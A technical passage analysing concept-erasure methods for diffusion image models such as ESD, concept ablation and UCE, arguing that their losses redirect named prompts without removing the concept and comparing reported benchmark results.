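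The factoring suggests a simpler explanation. The layers that process images are the same whether UCE erases 500 artists or none, and the original model would draw equally poor pictures if it received the same altered text vectors. If M maps n artists exactly to "art", it also maps every difference between two of those artists to zero. This can remove up to n − 1 of the 768 dimensions of the text space, or 99 dimensions for 100 artists and 499 for 500. As the number of erased artists rises from 100 to 500, the preserve list also shrinks from 900 artists to 500, so fewer vectors constrain M. MS-COCO captions are on neither list, but their vectors lie in the same space. The fit is not exact in practice, so M probably compresses many of these directions instead of eliminating them.

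A second experiment supports this reading. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, varied how many others they preserved, and checked 100 artists who were on neither list. The styles of those 100 stayed almost unchanged only when at least 500 others were preserved. Preserving vectors also protects nearby vectors because M has to act almost like the identity matrix on everything the preserved vectors span.

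With only a few targets, UCE's side effects can be small even without a preserve list. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten object classes one at a time, average recognition, initially 78.2%, fell to 2.6% for the erased class and rose to 79.8% for the others. With ESD-u, recognition fell to 12.6% for the erased class and 63.2% for the others. When UCE erased all ten classes at once, recognition of those classes fell to 4.0%, and the CLIP score on MS-COCO fell only to 31.02.

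### Editing only the last token

A prompt has one text vector per token, but UCE represents each concept by a single vector. For a name of several tokens, it maps the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor. It uses the last token because, as *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) points out, CLIP's text encoder lets each token take in information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" has access to the whole name.

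But the earlier tokens keep their own vectors, and these sometimes matter more. When Zhang and colleagues erased "golf ball" with "sphere" as the anchor, a classifier still recognised a golf ball in 56% of images. For "cassette player" with "box" as the anchor, the figure was 12%. The first word identifies the object in both cases, and "golf" followed by something that reads as "sphere" still describes a golf ball quite well.

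Zhang and colleagues then changed the edit to cover every token of the name. They report that recognition fell from 12% to 2%, and that the loss on other classes fell from 20.8 to 16.2 percentage points. They attribute these figures to the golf ball, but the starting values are those of the cassette player. In Gandikota and colleagues' own tests, only 0.8% of golf balls and no cassette players remained, so the choice of anchor or other details of the setup must affect the results a great deal.

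Tokens after the name cause a different problem, because they contain information about it. *MACE* (2024) reports that this residual information is enough to bring the concept back, so it edits the accompanying words as well. In a prompt with "airplane", each of them receives the key it would have had if the prompt had said "sky". These targets are again old weights applied to text vectors, so this step also amounts to multiplying by a matrix on the text side.

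The same mixing makes preservation imperfect. The vector for "church" depends on its position in the prompt and the words before it, so an edit that preserves "church" in one sentence only approximately preserves it in another.

### UCE in newer models

UCE works poorly on Stable Diffusion XL, even though that model still has a U-Net with cross-attention. After Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh, a CLIP classifier still recognised the style in 86% of images, compared with 76% after concept ablation. They attribute UCE's poor performance to the number of parameters in W_k and W_v, which is about 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in XL.

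This explanation doesn't fit UCE's own solution. The edited matrix maps c to W_old (M c), so if M c closely matches a, the edit works however large W_old is. The concept seems more likely to reach the network through text vectors that the edit hardly changes, or through the pooled summary of the prompt, which XL feeds in separately. Novello and Tonello's remedy adds a penalty that sets most entries of W_k and W_v to zero. It lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 72%, but recognition of Picasso, which the edit should have preserved, fell to 58%, compared with 98% after UCE. Because this penalty acts on individual entries of W, the result no longer factors into W_old M.

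Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX depart further from the design that UCE assumes. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that U-Nets keep the text vectors fixed throughout sampling, whereas these transformers process text and image together and update the text vectors in every layer. An editor can still solve the least-squares problem for each matrix, and the solution still has W_old in front, but the edit is no longer equivalent to altering the prompt. From the second block onwards, the text vectors depend on the noisy image, so a concept no longer has one fixed vector c to put on the list. The text also passes from block to block alongside the edited keys and values, so the original wording can survive even an exact edit of the first block.

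Both models also use a pooled summary of the prompt to adjust all their layers. Kumar and colleagues found that their own method also had to intervene there to suppress concepts effectively.

They nevertheless applied UCE's formula to these models, with the empty token as the anchor. They also tested Infinity, a model that generates images piece by piece instead of by denoising. Infinity keeps its text vectors fixed and reads them through cross-attention in every layer, so the factoring applies there, except for one initial token built from a pooled summary. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested style or object before and after UCE targeted it. The figures after the edit are 100% minus the removal rates Kumar and colleagues report.

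| Model | Styles, unedited | Styles, after UCE | Objects, unedited | Objects, after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 94.3% | 15.6% |
| FLUX | 31.8% | 32.6% | 95.3% | 12.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 95.6% | 27.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 96.4% | 24.7% |

On FLUX, UCE's reported removal rate for styles is 67%, but the classifier also failed to recognise the style in 68% of the unedited model's images, so the edit had no measurable effect on styles. UCE did suppress objects, more strongly on the two joint transformers than on Infinity. A valid factoring therefore doesn't guarantee a strong edit. M still has to move all the text vectors that carry the concept, and Infinity's text encoder, a version of T5, lets every token take in information from the whole prompt.

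Kumar and colleagues also found that UCE deteriorates when concepts are removed one after another instead of all at once. Where the factoring holds, this is because a second edit changes W_old M₁ to W_old M₁M₂, which applies M₂ to the first target's vector before M₁. Unless the second edit preserves that vector, M₁ no longer acts on the vector it was designed to redirect.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty with FLUX by applying UCE's formula earlier in the model, to the text encoders' embedding layers, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on its position or neighbours. The edit again amounts to giving the original model different text vectors, whatever kind of attention follows. Average recognition of the ten object classes fell from 90.6% to 23.9%. The classifier no longer recognised five of the classes at all, but it still recognised churches in 63% of images, gas pumps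 in 73% and golf balls in 76%.

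## Why none of the three losses requires the unconditional prediction to change

ESD, concept ablation and UCE change what the model does with a concept's name. A model can minimize any of the three losses and still be able to denoise pictures of the concept when the name isn't in the prompt. The argument depends on which prompts each loss covers and how it uses the null prompt.

### The prompts in each loss

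| Method | Prompts at which the loss evaluates the edited model | Noisy images covered | Role of the null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Target prompt | Samples from the edited model, given the target prompt | The frozen model's prediction for it is part of the target |
| Concept ablation | Target prompts, and anchor prompts if the extra denoising loss is on | Noised pictures generated from anchor prompts | None |
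| UCE, erasing a style | Text vectors on the edit and preserve lists | None | None, unless the editor lists it for preservation |
| UCE, moderating nudity | Text vectors on the edit and preserve lists | None | Its original keys and values are the target |

In ESD and in UCE's moderation, the null prompt supplies fixed numbers from the original model. Concept ablation doesn't use the null prompt. If someone using UCE puts it on the preserve list, the loss penalises any change to its keys and values. None of the losses contains a term that decreases when ε_θ(x_t, ∅) moves away from ε*(x_t, ∅).

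ESD-u also doesn't require the unconditional prediction to change, because its loss evaluates the edited model only at the target prompt. The "u" refers to what Gandikota and colleagues call the unconditional layers, not to the unconditional prediction.

### A model that reaches the optimum and loses nothing

Take the original model and put a rule in front of it:

ε_θ(x_t, y) = T(x_t) if y is a target prompt, and ε*(x_t, y) for every other y.

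T(x_t) is the output the loss specifies for the noisy image x_t. For ESD, it is the negatively guided target. If the model outputs T(x_t) for every x_t, the error is zero whichever noisy images the training loop samples.

For model-based concept ablation, T is the original prediction for the matching anchor prompt. The rule leaves the anchor's prediction unchanged, so the two predictions in the loss agree. There is also an extra denoising loss on anchor pictures. If the sampler used guidance to generate those pictures, the best prediction for them differs from ε*(x_t, a). The rule can then return that best prediction for both the anchor and target prompts while keeping the original output for the null prompt. The noise-based variant works the same way, except that its minimum loss is above zero.

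This model is a prompt filter. For concept ablation, it replaces "Grumpy Cat" with "cat" and then runs the unedited network. For ESD, a blacklist that switches to negative guidance whenever the prompt contains the concept's name reaches the same optimal loss as a perfect edit. The loss therefore doesn't capture the contrast that Gandikota and colleagues draw in the ESD paper between erasure and "simple blacklisting methods", which they consider easy to circumvent.

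*BEM* (2026), an erasure method for flow-matching models that learns its own measure of mismatch, makes the same point about its training loss. Zero loss means that the edited model matches its target where it was trained, but it doesn't show how well the model erases the concept. *BEM* therefore judges each candidate measure by how far the resulting model's prediction for the concept's prompt has moved towards the anchor's, and by how well the anchor's prediction has been preserved. Both criteria still measure redirection, because neither checks whether the model can denoise the concept without its name.

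UCE needs a separate argument because its least-squares problem has a single solution, and one matrix can't treat each prompt independently. The edit amounts to multiplying text vectors by M, so the edited model's unconditional prediction is always one the original model would make, either for the null prompt or for a slightly different text.

The three losses reach their optimum whether or not the unconditional prediction changes, and this holds even though a real U-Net cannot follow an arbitrary rule. The network receives text vectors, and similar vectors tend to give similar predictions, so a fine-tuned edit will not be as clean as the filter. The filter is therefore an unreliable forecast of what training produces.

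### A half-noised picture of the concept

The two-component example shows how little an exact fit can change. The concept is the component at 3, which has a tenth of the probability, and everything else is at −2. If we mix the concept image x = 3 half and half with noise, so that m² = s² = 0.5 (ᾱ = 0.5 in many papers), a noise draw of zero gives the noisy point x_t = 0.707 × 3 = 2.12.

The concept's posterior probability at that point is

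p(c | x_t) = 1/(1 + 9 exp(1.25 − 7.5)) = 0.98.

The original model's estimates of the clean value are 3.00 with the concept's prompt, 2.96 with the null prompt and 0.50 for the complement. An exact ESD fit with η = 1 doubles the null-prompt estimate and subtracts the concept's, which gives 2.91. The table compares this with two exact anchor edits. The "Average" column adds 0.98 times the estimate for prompt c to 0.02 times the complement's 0.50.

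| Model | Estimate, prompt c | Average | Estimate, null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| ESD, η = 1 | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.96 |
| Anchor: the other component | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.96 |
| Anchor: the null prompt | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.96 |

Given the concept's name, the model misidentifies this point only when the anchor is at the other component. ESD lowers the estimate by 0.09, and even with guidance at α = 7.5, the ESD model's estimate is 2.64, still close to the concept. Using the null prompt as the anchor lowers the estimate by 0.04. In all three cases, the model recovers the concept under the null prompt as well as it did before the edit.

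In an ideally trained model, the unconditional prediction is the posterior-weighted average of the conditional ones, as in the table's first row. After the edits, this average no longer matches the null prompt's 2.96. For ESD, no choice of weights can restore the match, because both conditional estimates are below 2.96. The same is true with the other component as the anchor, where both estimates are 0.50. With the null prompt as the anchor, the average matches only if the complement has zero weight.

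This mismatch does not force the unconditional prediction to change. The averaging relation comes from training on one set of captioned images. The network's design does not enforce it, and the edits don't train on such a set. A model's unconditional prediction can therefore be inconsistent with its conditional ones, and none of the three losses penalises the inconsistency.

Restoring the relation would not require removal either. Suppose someone kept the original training images and changed only the captions, putting "Grumpy Cat" on pictures of other cats and "angry cat" on pictures of Grumpy Cat. Ideal training on this dataset would make the prompt "Grumpy Cat" produce other cats. The images would be the same, so the unconditional prediction would be too. The averages would match again because other prompts would account for the pictures of Grumpy Cat. An anchor edit therefore imitates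 training on recaptioned data, while removal imitates training on data without the concept.

Recaptioning a dataset can't produce ESD's exact target. The images captioned c can't include more images of any kind than the dataset contains, but ESD's target multiplies the original density by a factor proportional to 1/p(c | x)^η, which grows without limit as p(c | x) approaches zero.

### Gradient ascent

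Other objectives act more directly on the network's ability to denoise the concept. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adding noise to pictures of the concept and updating the weights so that the network predicts the noise worse. Kumari and colleagues compared concept ablation with a baseline of this kind. Lu and colleagues ran a version with 500 generated pictures per concept, each paired with the prompt that produced it. They stopped training after 60 steps, or after 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks, to limit the damage to the rest of the model.

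Gradient ascent differs from the three methods mainly in its noisy images. It trains on lightly noised pictures in which the concept is plainly visible, which ESD and concept ablation rarely do. But its prompts are captions, and the description of the method mentions no null prompt, so the filter argument applies here as well. A model would improve the gradient-ascent objective without limit if it made ever larger errors with the concept's captions and behaved as before with no caption.

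An editor could include the null prompt by dropping some captions, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did in training. The objective would then require the unconditional prediction to get worse on pictures of the concept, but not specify how much worse. In the half-noised example, the original model's average squared error on concept images is 0.5 with the concept's prompt, because some of the noise cannot be inferred. A model trained without the concept would have an error of 6.75. Nothing in the objective stops gradient ascent at that level, which is why the number of steps matters so much.

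### Training the null prompt on the complement

A more precise objective trains the null prompt on pictures of everything except the concept:

E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)‖², with x_0 drawn from p(x | ¬c).

The optimum of this loss is the complement's noise prediction. At the half-noised point, the null prompt would then give 0.50 instead of 2.96, so minimizing it does require the unconditional prediction to change.

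*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) derives the complement's score for use in sampling, as the basis of DNG. It describes the result as equivalent to guidance with a hypothetical prompt meaning "everything but c".

An editor could use the same formula as a training target for the null prompt, by multiplying the guidance vector by the posterior odds and subtracting the result from the original prediction. At the half-noised point, the odds are about 58, so a constant η = 1 would produce far less change than removal requires.

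Training only the null prompt would leave the concept's own prompt working, and guidance would make that prompt more effective. At the half-noised point, the difference between the clean estimates for prompt c and the null prompt would grow from 0.04 to 2.50. Retraining on a filtered dataset avoids this because filtering removes the concept's pictures under every caption, including the empty one.

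### ACE trains the null prompt in the opposite direction

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, start from a weakness of edits that depend on the concept's name. A user can upload a picture of Pikachu and ask for sunglasses. The request doesn't contain the word "Pikachu", so an ESD edit has no prompt to act on. ACE therefore trains the unconditional prediction too, with the target

ε_θ(x_t, ∅) ← ε*(x_t, ∅) + η_u [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)].

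The sign is positive, so training moves the null prompt towards the concept. The benefit comes from guidance, which pushes away from whatever the null prompt predicts. With g for the original guidance vector of c, and a prompt y whose own prediction has not moved, the guided prediction becomes

ε*(∅) + α [ε*(y) − ε*(∅)] − (α − 1) η_u g.

The first two terms are what the original model would give for y. The last term pushes away from the concept, whatever the user typed. At η_u = 1, the formula is the same as the one for putting c in the negative prompt of every request. ACE builds the effect of that negative prompt into the weights.

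This is again redirection, because the new null prompt denoises the concept slightly better than the old one, with an estimate of 3.00 instead of 2.96 at the half-noised point. The protection also depends on guidance and disappears at α = 1. If a user enters no text, the two predictions in the guidance formula are the same, so guidance has no effect at any scale. An exactly fitted model with η_u = 1 would then generate the concept every time, whereas the original model in the example did so one time in ten.

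Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loss raises the risk of the concept appearing in images generated with the null prompt. To reduce this risk and protect related concepts, they randomly choose another concept and subtract part of its guidance vector from the target. They also add a loss that holds the predictions for a set of related concepts at their original values.

ACE keeps ESD's loss for the concept's own prompt. Without the random correction, and with both strengths set to 1, an exactly fitted ACE model prompted with the concept's name at α = 7.5 steers 14g away from the concept, compared with 7.5g in ESD. But leaving the prompt empty and entering the concept as the negative prompt steers the model 14g towards the concept, compared with 6.5g in an exactly fitted ESD model.

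### A loss that does redirect the null prompt away from the concept

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train both predictions, but move both away from the concept. They observe that training with text prompts does not explicitly constrain generation without text. Their method starts from pairs of images, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy without it. The edit makes a Van Gogh painting realistic, changes a celebrity's face, or puts clothes on a nude figure.

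Training adds noise to the first image, and the target is the noise prediction that leads to the second. If x_ref is the edited copy, the target is

(x_t − m_t x_ref)/s_t,

which is the mixing equation solved for the noise with x_ref as the clean image. The loss applies this target with equal weight under the original caption and under the null prompt. A further term keeps the model's predictions on noised versions of the edited copies close to the original model's.

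In the example, suppose that the edited copy of every concept image is five units to the left. The target for the null prompt at the half-noised point is then −2.00. This is a stronger requirement than removal in the complement sense, which gives an estimate of 0.50. The complement's prediction still uses the noisy point as evidence, so its estimate is to the right of −2, towards that point. The target of Xiang and colleagues ignores that evidence and uses a chosen replacement instead.

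A model that returned the original unconditional prediction would have a large error under this loss, so the filter argument fails for the null prompt. The argument still applies to prompts outside the training pairs, because a loss over a finite list of prompts does not constrain predictions for other prompts, even if an editor adds the null prompt to the list.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. Their distinction is close to the one between redirection and removal, but it also covers how sampling behaves. After a destructive edit, guidance still pushes towards the concept, but the model now assigns such images a low probability, so sampling produces a similar image that is still likely.

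A destructive edit should therefore keep replacing the erased concept with the same neighbouring concept, because the push still has a definite direction, while an avoidant edit should produce more varied replacements. Lu and colleagues add that this test can fail, since avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement. For example, an edit that maps "Grumpy Cat" to the anchor "British Shorthair Cat" gives a consistent replacement by redirection alone.

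By their objectives, ESD, concept ablation and UCE are all avoidance methods. Lu and colleagues also classify ESD and UCE this way, based on how the edited models behave. They classify gradient ascent as destruction, which one could not have inferred from the prompts in its loss. Training all the network's weights on images where the concept is visible apparently matters as well. Lu and colleagues don't treat the two categories as absolute. Some methods look destructive when an attacker searches for a prompt and avoidant when the model receives part of an image.

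### Two claims of complete removal

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "directly removes the concept from the model's parameters", which they said made the weights safe to distribute. ESD does change the parameters permanently, but that doesn't mean the concept is absent from them, and the weights would be safe in the sense they mean only if it were.

The loss doesn't establish that absence, because a model with the full original ability can satisfy it. The paper also describes the training more narrowly than its claim, with only the conditional prediction guided away from the concept after fine-tuning. Its best evidence for a wider effect comes from ESD-u, which reduced nudity on a benchmark where many prompts don't mention nudity, so the effect reached beyond the one prompt in the loss. But every image in that test came from a text prompt with guidance on, so the test doesn't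 isolate the unconditional prediction. The paper also reports edits that removed only typical details, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and left the larger object in place.

The other two papers describe their results more cautiously in places. Kumari and colleagues speak of ablating a concept from the weights, but they say in their abstract that the method prevents the model from generating the concept "given its text condition", which is what their loss trains it to do. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues say the edit erases the concept from the model's generations. This holds when the model generates the concept from the text vectors that M redirects.

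Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, go further and present complete erasure as the conclusion of a proof. Their method generates a denoising path from a safe anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed", and trains the model to follow the same path when given the target prompt. It rewards all such paths equally. Their proposition assumes that the training loss reaches zero and that the original model satisfies a matching condition for the anchor. It then reasons in three steps:

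1. Every denoising step has the same distribution under the target prompt as it had under the anchor prompt in the original model.
2. The finished images therefore have the same distribution too, p_θ(x_0 | c) = p*(x_0 | a).
3. Hence the visual concept unique to c is completely erased.

The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow. The filter model described above meets the assumptions and gives anchor images for the target prompt, but retains the concept everywhere else. The paper's terminology may hide this gap, because it calls p(x_0 | c) a "marginal" image distribution on the grounds that it averages over the intermediate noisy images. That distribution still depends on the prompt c, so it is not the marginal p(x) that the null prompt represents. The proof does establish that the target prompt becomes no more likely to produce the concept than the anchor was.

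The paper's experiments also don't show complete erasure. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for prompts that bring the concept back, still succeeded on 33.89% of nudity prompts, though this is far below the 78.81% for ESD. This result doesn't refute the proposition, since a trained model never reaches exactly zero loss, but it shows that "completely erased" is a poor description of the resulting model.

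### Removal can happen without being required

The filter model proves that a perfect loss does not imply removal, but not that training leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged. The model uses many of the same weights for the null prompt and the target prompt, so fine-tuning only on "Grumpy Cat" may damage its ability to denoise images of the cat with no prompt, even though the loss doesn't reward this.

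*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) offers evidence that some edits remove a concept more thoroughly than others. Zhu adds a small correction to each denoising step of a frozen model and searches for the set of corrections with the smallest total size that brings the concept back. In theory, the minimum total size is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the concept unaided. A larger minimum means the concept is harder to revive.

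The average cost was 257.6 for five ESD models, 145.9 for thirteen UCE models and only 4.2 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling without editing the weights. In a stricter test that required two separate image recognisers to detect the concept, the search recovered it from two of five ESD models and all eight UCE models tested. Because the costs fall when the search runs for longer, Zhu relies on their ranking rather than their absolute values, and concludes that fine-tuning removes the concept from the model's score.

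Redirection alone could produce the same ranking, because Zhu ran the search with the concept's prompt and with guidance on. Under those conditions, an ESD model pushes the sample away from the concept, and the corrections have to overcome that push. A UCE model steers the sample towards an anchor, which is usually easier for the corrections to overcome.

In the two-component example, the exact ESD target produces the concept in 0.3% of samples at α = 1, so the theoretical difficulty of reviving it, measured as −ln(probability), is about 5.8. The null prompt in the same model still produces the concept 10% of the time, which gives a difficulty of 2.3. The concept has become harder to revive from its own prompt, although the unconditional prediction has not changed. Running Zhu's search with the null prompt and no guidance would distinguish between the two explanations.

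## How shared weights carry the edit beyond the listed prompts

A U-Net uses the same weights for every prompt. The weights that training changes to alter the prediction for "nudity" also help compute the predictions for "a crowded beach" and for the null prompt, so the edit can also affect prompts that weren't listed.

A single step of gradient descent shows how the change spreads. Let r = ε_θ(x_t, c) − T(x_t) be the remaining error on the target prompt, where T is the output that the loss specifies. Let J(x_t, y) be the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the trained weights. After a small step of size ρ, the prediction for any other noisy image x′_t and prompt y has changed by about

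Δε_θ(x′_t, y) ≈ −2ρ J(x′_t, y) J(x_t, c)ᵀ r.

The unconditional prediction stays the same only if this product is zero for y = ∅. That is unlikely, because the model processes the empty prompt and the target prompt with mostly the same computation, so their derivatives are similar. ESD uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, but the prompts still share those weights. At the start of ESD training, r equals (1 + η) g, so any prediction that responds to the update in the same way as the target prompt's prediction also moves along −g, away from the concept.

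### Two routes to the null prompt

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, for concepts such as nudity that should disappear regardless of the prompt. They recommend ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, for edits tied to a name, such as an artist's.

ESD-x reaches the null prompt through the text vectors. If e_j are the target prompt's text vectors and δ_j is the gradient of the loss with respect to the key computed from e_j, a gradient step changes W_k by −ρ Σ_j δ_j e_jᵀ. The key for any text vector e then shifts by

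−ρ Σ_j δ_j (e_jᵀ e),

so it moves to the extent that e overlaps with the target prompt's vectors. The null prompt overlaps with them a great deal. The start token comes before all the others, so CLIP gives it the same vector in every prompt. After a short name such as "nudity", most of the 77 positions also hold the same padding token as in the null prompt, although their vectors carry traces of the name. In addition, ESD-x trains the matrices that compute the queries and return the result to the image features, and these act on the image whatever the text is.

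ESD-u leaves the key and value weights unchanged and edits the weights that process image features. The prompt has no influence before the first cross-attention layer, so a change to the earlier layers has exactly the same effect for every prompt. In later layers, the concept's name affects processing only through the image features, so these layers process a partly denoised image with similar features in a similar way even when the prompt doesn't contain the name.

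*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) similarly uses one edit to rewrite the cross-attention matrices and cut the link between text and concept, and another to shrink the self-attention matrices and suppress the visual patterns that remain.

### Van Gogh's style and nudity

When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, aspects of that style also disappeared from pictures in many other artists' styles. With ESD-x, the effect was mostly confined to prompts that name Van Gogh.

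Even ESD-x measurably changes the images generated from other prompts. For ten erased artists, the average LPIPS distance between the original and edited models' images was 0.38 for the erased style and 0.21 for unrelated styles. Viewers noticed less change in the unrelated styles than we would expect from the LPIPS distance. They gave images in the style of artists who had not been erased an average rating of 2.92 for resembling the artist's real work, compared with 3.21 before any edit.

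The edit also spreads to prompts with a similar meaning. The original model drew the Eiffel Tower in 79 of 100 images whose prompts named it. After ESD-x edits on paraphrases that never named the tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", it drew the tower in an average of 38.

For nudity, a wide effect is the purpose of the edit. ESD-u's cut from 796 to 134 flagged images was on the I2P benchmark, where many prompts don't mention nudity. The paper also compares the two versions on I2P by the average probability of unsafe content, according to a pair of classifiers, after erasing only the word "nudity":

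| I2P category | Original | ESD-u, η = 1 | ESD-u, η = 3 | ESD-x, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

At the same η, ESD-u reduced flagged images in the sexual category by about two thirds, and ESD-x by about one third. ESD-u also had the larger effect in every other category. Some of the effect in those categories may come from removing nudity, which one of the two classifiers detects.

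How far the null prompt moved is harder to judge. Suppose that, on a given noisy image, the prediction for an ordinary prompt y moves κ_y times as far as the target prompt's, and the unconditional prediction κ_∅ times as far. With an exact ESD fit, the guided prediction for y then changes by

−(1 + η) [α κ_y − (α − 1) κ_∅] g.

The two shifts oppose each other because guidance pushes away from the null prompt's prediction. If only that prediction had moved, the edit would have steered every other prompt towards nudity. At α = 7.5, the edit suppresses nudity for y only if κ_y is more than about 0.87 times κ_∅. The drop in nudity on I2P is therefore good evidence that the prompts' own predictions moved, but the null prompt's prediction could have moved nearly as far or not at all.

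### Word embeddings, cross-attention or the full U-Net

Kumari and colleagues tested concept ablation on three sets of weights: the word embeddings at the input of the text encoder, the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and the whole U-Net. For objects and characters, tuning each set suppressed the target about equally well. Tuning the embeddings did slightly less damage to related concepts than tuning cross-attention did.

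The embedding version still produced the cat when "Grumpy Cat" was slightly misspelt, whereas the cross-attention version also suppressed the misspelt name. This is probably because a misspelling splits into different tokens, whose embeddings training did not change, and the rest of the model still maps those tokens to the cat. Changes to W_k and W_v affect every text vector that resembles the target's, whatever the prompt's wording.

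Embedding tuning is the closest of the three to pure redirection. If training changes only the embeddings of the target's words, the unconditional prediction can't change, because the null prompt doesn't contain those words and the U-Net is frozen. The misspelling test shows that such a narrow edit is less robust when the target's name is misspelled.

In the cross-attention version, the code follows an earlier fine-tuning method and blocks gradients through the first text token, which every prompt shares, including the null prompt. This stops training from using that token to change the target's prediction, but the token's key and value can still shift when the other tokens change the matrices that produce them. For memorised images, tuning the whole U-Net worked best, with 800 training steps in most cases instead of the usual 200.

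### Damage to neighbouring concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread with EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to the one being erased. When the target is "cat", for example, "kitten" is a synonym and "tiger" is a similar object that should survive. Other groups pair an artist with similar artists, or the sun with the moon. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

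| Requested concept | Original | After ESD | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object | 86.5 | 24.5 | 41.8 |
| Synonyms of the object | 90.2 | 50.5 | 68.3 |
| Similar objects | 85.0 | 65.9 | 82.7 |
| Erased artist | 72.3 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
| Paraphrases for the artist | 80.7 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| Similar artists | 69.0 | 40.3 | 61.0 |
| Other half of a pair | 88.5 | 70.6 | 86.1 |

The clearest case is artist styles, where ESD lowered recognition by 19 points for paraphrases of the erased artist and by 29 points for other artists. An edit that removed one artist's style from the model should lower recognition more for the paraphrases, because they refer to that style and other artists' names do not. For objects, recognition fell more for synonyms than for other objects, as expected, but half of the synonym images still showed the erased object.

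UCE disturbed related concepts much less by this measure, though its images had more visible flaws. After it erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored images of related concepts at 72.4 for freedom from artefacts, down from 87.7. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also preferred those from the original model. When Amara and colleagues added concepts such as "tiger" to the list to preserve, the damage shrank but cats began to reappear, as one would expect if the model uses the same weights to generate both animals.

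The damage also depends on how close a prompt is to the erased concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave an ESD-x model with "cat" erased 40 prompts for dogs and 40 for trucks, all of which the original model had drawn correctly. The edited model still drew 32 of the dogs and all 40 trucks. ESD-u can damage a much wider range of concepts. In the ten-class test of Gandikota and colleagues, erasing "French horn" lowered recognition of the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" lowered it only from 78.7% to 71.6%, but over half of the church images still showed a church.

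General quality scores can miss damage to other concepts. The ESD-u model with nudity erased had a slightly better FID on MS-COCO captions than the original, 13.68 against 14.50. But *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that erasing "nudity" harms images of "woman" and "person". It also reports that adding a loss term to preserve the null prompt hasn't resolved the conflict between erasing one concept and keeping others.

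### Holding the unconditional prediction in place

Hong, Lee and Woo (2023), in *All but One*, designed a loss to counter this spread. It has two parts. One makes the edited model's guidance vector for c match the original guidance vector for a replacement concept. The other is

λ ‖ε_θ(x_t, ∅) − ε*(x_t, ∅)‖²,

the term that ESD and concept ablation lack. It penalises removal directly, so an edit that minimises it is redirection by design.

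SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, measures drift between images of 1,000 random objects generated from the same starting noise before and after erasing "nudity". The last column gives a detector's average confidence that images meant to show nudity actually show it.

| Model | SSIM with the original's images | Nudity confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.69 |
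| ESD | 0.231 | 0.04 |
| Concept ablation | 0.657 | 0.45 |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.762 | 0.33 |

ESD changed the layout of unrelated pictures almost completely, though FID barely changed. The layout changes could come from the unconditional prediction, which is used in every guided image, or from the predictions for the object prompts themselves. SSIM on finished images can't show which is responsible. Hong and colleagues also found that the degradation from ESD was worse for short prompts. This is consistent with the overlap in padding, because a short prompt shares more of its text vectors with "nudity" than a long one.

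*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker version of the penalty. It keeps the null prompt's prediction close to the original, but only on pure noise. No concept is visible in pure noise, so the penalty doesn't constrain how the model denoises a recognisable picture.

Results from ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that erasure may change the model's prediction for the null prompt. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on narrow datasets produce clearly worse images without a prompt, and that this also harms their prompted images. The comparison with erasure is loose because such fine-tuning trains the null prompt directly on the narrow data. The paper's remedy is to take the unconditional prediction from a different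 pretrained model. Similarly, sampling an ESD model with the original model's unconditional prediction would show how much of the change in its images comes from the null prompt.

### Comparisons on the same noisy image

Finished images mix the effects of many denoising steps, so the cleanest test gives the original and edited models the same noisy image and compares their outputs. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on pure noise, measuring the squared distance between the noise predictions of the original model and an ESD model with "nudity" erased. The distance was large for "nudity" and "naked" but small for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure", so the shift fades even among words for the same subject. ESD's push is strong at pure noise, where no concept is visible yet, so the distances don't show whether the model can still denoise a nude figure.

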